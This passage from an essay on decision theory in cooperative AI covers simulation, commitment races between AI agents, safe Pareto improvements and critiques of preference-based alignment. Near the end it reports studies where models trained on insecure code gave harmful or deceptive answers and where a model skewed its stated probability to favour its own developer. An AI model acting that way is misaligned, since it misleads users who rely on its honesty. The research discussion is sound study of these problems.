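An agent that others can simulate may also not know whether it is the real agent or a simulation. Suppose player 1 can send $10 to player 2, the money triples on the way, and player 2 can then return some of it. A selfish player 2 would return nothing, so player 1 has no reason to send anything. But suppose player 1 first simulates player 2, and sends the money only if the simulation returns $12. If player 2 thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, and expects the other version of itself to return $12, it should return $12 too. This costs it $12 if it is real, but if it is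 the simulation, player 1 sends the money and the real player 2 gains $18.

Philosophers disagree about what credence an agent should have when it may have been in the same situation before and forgotten it. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine a car with an AI that wakes up to take control in an emergency and remembers nothing afterwards. Half of all drivers are good and will have one emergency, and the other half are bad and will have two. When the AI wakes up, some philosophers would have it assign a credence of 1/2 to its driver being good, because it was certain to wake up at least once with either kind of driver. Others would have it assign 1/3, because only a third of awakenings happen with good drivers. Roughly, a credence of 1/2 leads to good choices if the AI follows evidential decision theory, and 1/3 does if it considers only what its acts cause. This is awkward for the standard theory,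 in which an agent's credences don't depend on its rule for choosing.

Other researchers in the field rely less on the assumption that players are rational. In 2020 Allan Dafoe and colleagues organised the field's problems around four capabilities: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions. They treated understanding as something researchers have to create, whereas assuming common knowledge of rationality means taking much of it for granted. In a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Lewis Hammond and colleagues divided failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. They included collusion because cooperation can be harmful, for example when pricing programs keep prices high. This classification depends on what agents want, but several of the causes in the report, such as unstable feedback between systems, can do harm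 even if no agent has coherent preferences. Automated traders, for instance, played a major role in the flash crash of 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% in a very short time.

### Clifton's reservations

Clifton warns that formal tools may be of little use for understanding the systems that developers actually build. A system that learns by trial and error may rely on a tangle of heuristics that is hard to capture with a utility function. The tests of language models partly support this worry, since a model's consistency depends on the subject and on how small the differences between the options are.

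People will also take part, as users and overseers, and they bargain differently from the theory. Suppose that two agents have to share ten hours on a computer, that each hour is worth 3 units to A and 1 to B, and that neither gets anything unless they agree. Theorists have proposed several rules for dividing the hours:

| Rule | Hours for A | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 10 | 30 | 0 |
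| Highest product (Nash's solution) | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Highest minimum | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Of these, only Nash's solution gives the same answer whatever unit we use for each agent's utility. It therefore fits von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, which we can't compare between people. But in experiments people often agree on other divisions. Clifton doesn't expect overseers to use rational bargaining strategies systematically. Clifton also says that AI systems trained alongside other agents might learn human habits, such as punishing unfair offers even when this leaves them worse off. If they do, threats that a selfish agent would never carry out could become credible.

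An agent that reads another program's code also faces logical uncertainty. The code determines what the program will do, but the agent may be unable to work it out in time. Logical induction assigns credences to such facts, though according to Clifton it has flaws when used to make decisions.

Misspecification is especially dangerous when an agent considers binding itself. In the game of chicken above, let q be the probability that the other driver drives on. Driving on is worth 1 − 11q and swerving is worth −2q, so driving on is better if q is below about 11%. If an agent's model puts q at 5% once the agent visibly locks its steering wheel, locking it looks worth 0.45. But if the model leaves out drivers who never give in to threats, and q is really 20%, locking the wheel is worth −1.2. An agent that left the wheel free could still swerve when it saw that the other driver would not, and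 lose 2 instead of 10.

An agent that makes a binding commitment loses the chance to change course if it discovers that its model was wrong. It undervalues this chance because its calculation leaves out the possibilities that would make the chance useful. Yet waiting is also risky, because the other driver may lock the wheel first. Clifton worries that AI systems might race to make such commitments. A safer commitment is to carry out a threat only if the other side rejects a particular compromise. If both sides name the same compromise, neither carries out its threat. This approach fails if they use different bargaining rules or estimate the payoffs slightly differently.

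An agent that distrusts its model could use a range of probabilities instead of one. If q could be anywhere between 5% and 20%, an agent following the maxmin rule would swerve rather than lock the wheel, because the lowest expected payoff is −0.4 for swerving and −1.2 for locking. Clifton suggests starting from theories of this kind, but they help only if the range includes the true probability.

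The agent might also expect to think of new hypotheses later. Clifton knew of no decision theory that allows an agent's set of hypotheses to change, but he overlooked some work in economics. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that a new possibility should reduce credence in the old ones by the same proportion. If someone has credences of 60% and 40% in two hypotheses and then gives a third 50%, the first two should fall to 30% and 20%. In 2017 they extended the theory to people who expect to discover outcomes they can't yet describe. But the theory derives a person's attitude to the unknown from her preferences, so the designer of an AI system can't use it to decide how cautious the system should be.

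Clifton also warns that naive use of idealised models may do more harm than good, and notes that critics have said this of some Cold War strategy.

### What has replaced the 2020 agenda

According to its *Research* page, the Center on Long-Term Risk now does most of its work under two newer agendas, one on "safe Pareto improvements" and one on the personas of language models, so the earlier agenda no longer describes its priorities.

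A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, they could agree to simulate a war instead of fighting it, provided that nobody changes their demands. They would all avoid the damage of fighting if they would otherwise have gone to war, and nothing would change if they would have settled anyway.

But the agreement can change their demands. In the earlier case of the two equally strong countries, two demands of 45 give each country 50, and two demands of 55 lead to a war worth 40 to each. A country that thinks the other is 40% likely to demand 45 expects 47 from demanding 45 and 46 from demanding 55, so it demands 45. If a simulation replaces the war, two demands of 55 are worth 50 to each country, and the country now expects 52 from demanding 55. It therefore raises its demand, and an opponent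 that demands 45 gets 45 instead of 50. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists this incentive among the obstacles to getting agents to adopt such improvements, along with the problem of choosing between several possible improvements.

The new work also makes weaker assumptions about what agents believe. In a 2026 post, the Center rejects the assumption that agents play an equilibrium and recommends placing limits on their beliefs instead. Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written much of the work on safe Pareto improvements, also argues against precise credences, because he thinks any exact number is arbitrary when evidence is vague. Nobody has a good reason to put the chance of a war between AI systems at 3% rather than 6%, so a set of probabilities describes a reasonable person's uncertainty better. The usual reply is that an agent has to act anyway, and a rough guess is better than none. That reply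 is convincing for weather forecasts, which can be compared with thousands of days of weather, but less so for predictions of events that have never happened.

An agent that uses a set of probabilities often can't rank its options. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, a 2025 paper listed by the Center, DiGiovanni, Clifton and two colleagues propose setting aside the people for whom we can't tell which option is better. Suppose that a donation gives people alive today 10 units of welfare and changes later people's welfare by between −1,000 and +1,000. We can't tell whether the total effect is good, but if we set later people aside, we should donate. Rules of this kind can rank options in a circle, which raises the problem of money pumps again. The four researchers argue that a natural extension of their rule to series of choices avoids this problem.

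The work on personas relies on much less of the standard theory. Researchers study which traits a language model acquires in training and how far they spread. In one study on the Center's list, they trained models to write insecure code, and some then gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, in up to 50% of cases. Another study, from 2026, is evidence against treating models as Bayesians. In its test, a user who was considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than if it was OpenAI. The company's name is hardly evidence about the bubble, so the model's preferences seem to have influenced its stated credence, whereas Savage's theory keeps preferences and credences separate.

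### Should developers aim at preferences at all?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the standard theory both as a description of people and as a norm for AI systems. It also denies that developers should try to satisfy people's preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that models that treat people as noisily rational leave out systematic mistakes, and so fall short as descriptions of behaviour. They also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values when they have to choose, and may have no common scale for those values, for example when choosing between medicine and music. They therefore recommend models that keep such values separate, and models of how people use words like "cruel", which both describe and evaluate.

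Researchers on cooperative AI consider expected utility neither necessary nor sufficient as a norm. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation without it, as Petersen argued. Expected utility also doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable, so a perfectly coherent agent can be cruel. They suggest building tools whose preferences are coherent only within a task. A translation program, for instance, has to rank translations of a sentence, but it doesn't need a preference between a better translation and a world with more computers.

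Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system follow standards suited to its role instead of trying to satisfy preferences. They think everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate these standards. A general assistant, for example, would try to act as a good assistant should. If a man sets out for a salad but ends up eating a doughnut, his preferences change on the way, so an assistant that tries to satisfy them has to decide which ones count. A good assistant might ask him in advance whether he wants help avoiding the doughnut shop. When an AI system affects many people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to adding up their preferences, partly because people would have a reason to misstate them.

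This is a strong criticism of preferences as a target, but it leaves much of the standard theory in place. An assistant that gives medical advice still needs credences about illnesses and a way to weigh risks. The argument about the twitching robot implies that an assistant that always meets its role's standards also maximises some utility function, though developers would not find that function useful to write down. Under the proposal, people must still decide what a good assistant does when standards conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their arguments as brief and not decisive.

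The approach they criticise is common, though it is hard to say how common. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found that 87% of 94 alignment papers used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly. They started from four well-known papers about training AI systems on human preferences and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They gave priority to the most cited and kept those that dealt with values more than superficially. This selection favours papers that train models to earn a high reward. Smart and colleagues themselves call the result unsurprising, since maximising a reward is part of that method.

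Pairs of annotators agreed on this question 84% of the time, but two people will often agree by chance if most answers are "yes". Their agreement was only 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The survey is good evidence about one influential line of work up to 2024, but it doesn't give a percentage for alignment research in general, or for cooperative AI. A researcher can also train a model with a reward function without believing that people, or the finished model, maximise utility.

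### Which results survive weaker assumptions?

The assumption that agents are rational can be useful even though it is false. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that we should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. Researchers on cooperative AI have a further defence. If even rational agents would fight in some situation, making AI systems more rational won't prevent the fight, so designers need to change the situation. This argument supports using the theory to find dangers more than using it to prove safety, because real agents may fight where rational ones would not.

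Some results need very little of the theory, such as the argument for a selfish player to defect in a single prisoner's dilemma. Similarly, simulating a war is better than fighting it for almost any kind of agent, because the chances of winning are the same but the winner gets 100 instead of 90 and the loser gets 0 instead of −10. Buchak's theory and the 1992 version of prospect theory agree with expected utility that the simulation is better.

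A lottery can also work when the countries disagree somewhat about the odds. Suppose A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a war, and B thinks it has a 45% chance. War looks worth 60 to A and 35 to B after subtracting the losses from fighting, so both should accept a lottery that gives A a 60% to 65% chance. With these losses, an acceptable lottery exists as long as the countries' estimates of their own chances of winning a war add up to no more than 120%.

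Other results are fragile. If players follow grim trigger, a single mistake can permanently end their cooperation. Clifton calls the strategy extremely dangerous and suggests more forgiving punishments. In a model Conitzer and Catherine Moon studied in 2015, players learn of defections through a social network. As conditions changed gradually, the largest group that could sustain cooperation suddenly shrank from everyone to nobody.

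The argument for defecting throughout a game with a known last round is also fragile, because it assumes common knowledge of rationality. David Kreps and three other economists showed in 1982 that it can fail if a player thinks there is even a small chance that the other plays tit-for-tat. A selfish player then has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, and in a long enough game both players cooperate in most rounds.

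Some proposals try to avoid assuming that agents will settle on the same equilibrium. In 2021 Julian Stastny, Clifton and colleagues proposed norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different norms with different partners. Suppose the agents sharing the computer each punish any departure from their favourite rule. If A insists on the highest total and B on the highest minimum, each will treat the other as a defector. But if both would also accept Nash's solution, they can settle on that. In experiments, such policies substantially increased cooperation. However, an agent that accepts more rules is easier to exploit. If B knows that A would also accept the highest minimum, B can insist on it, and A gets 7.5 instead of 15.

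Sydney Levine, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed resource-rational contractualism in 2025. An AI system would try to act on the agreement that the people affected would reach, but would usually approximate it with methods that take less effort. A delivery robot might wait its turn in a queue, and consider what everyone would agree to only in unusual cases, such as when someone arrives with an injured child. This doesn't require one utility function for everybody, or people who bargain as the theory predicts, but it needs an account of what rational people would agree to and a way to decide when more thought is worthwhile. Both requirements bring back parts of the standard theory, including the difficulty of deciding how much weight to give the effort of thinking.
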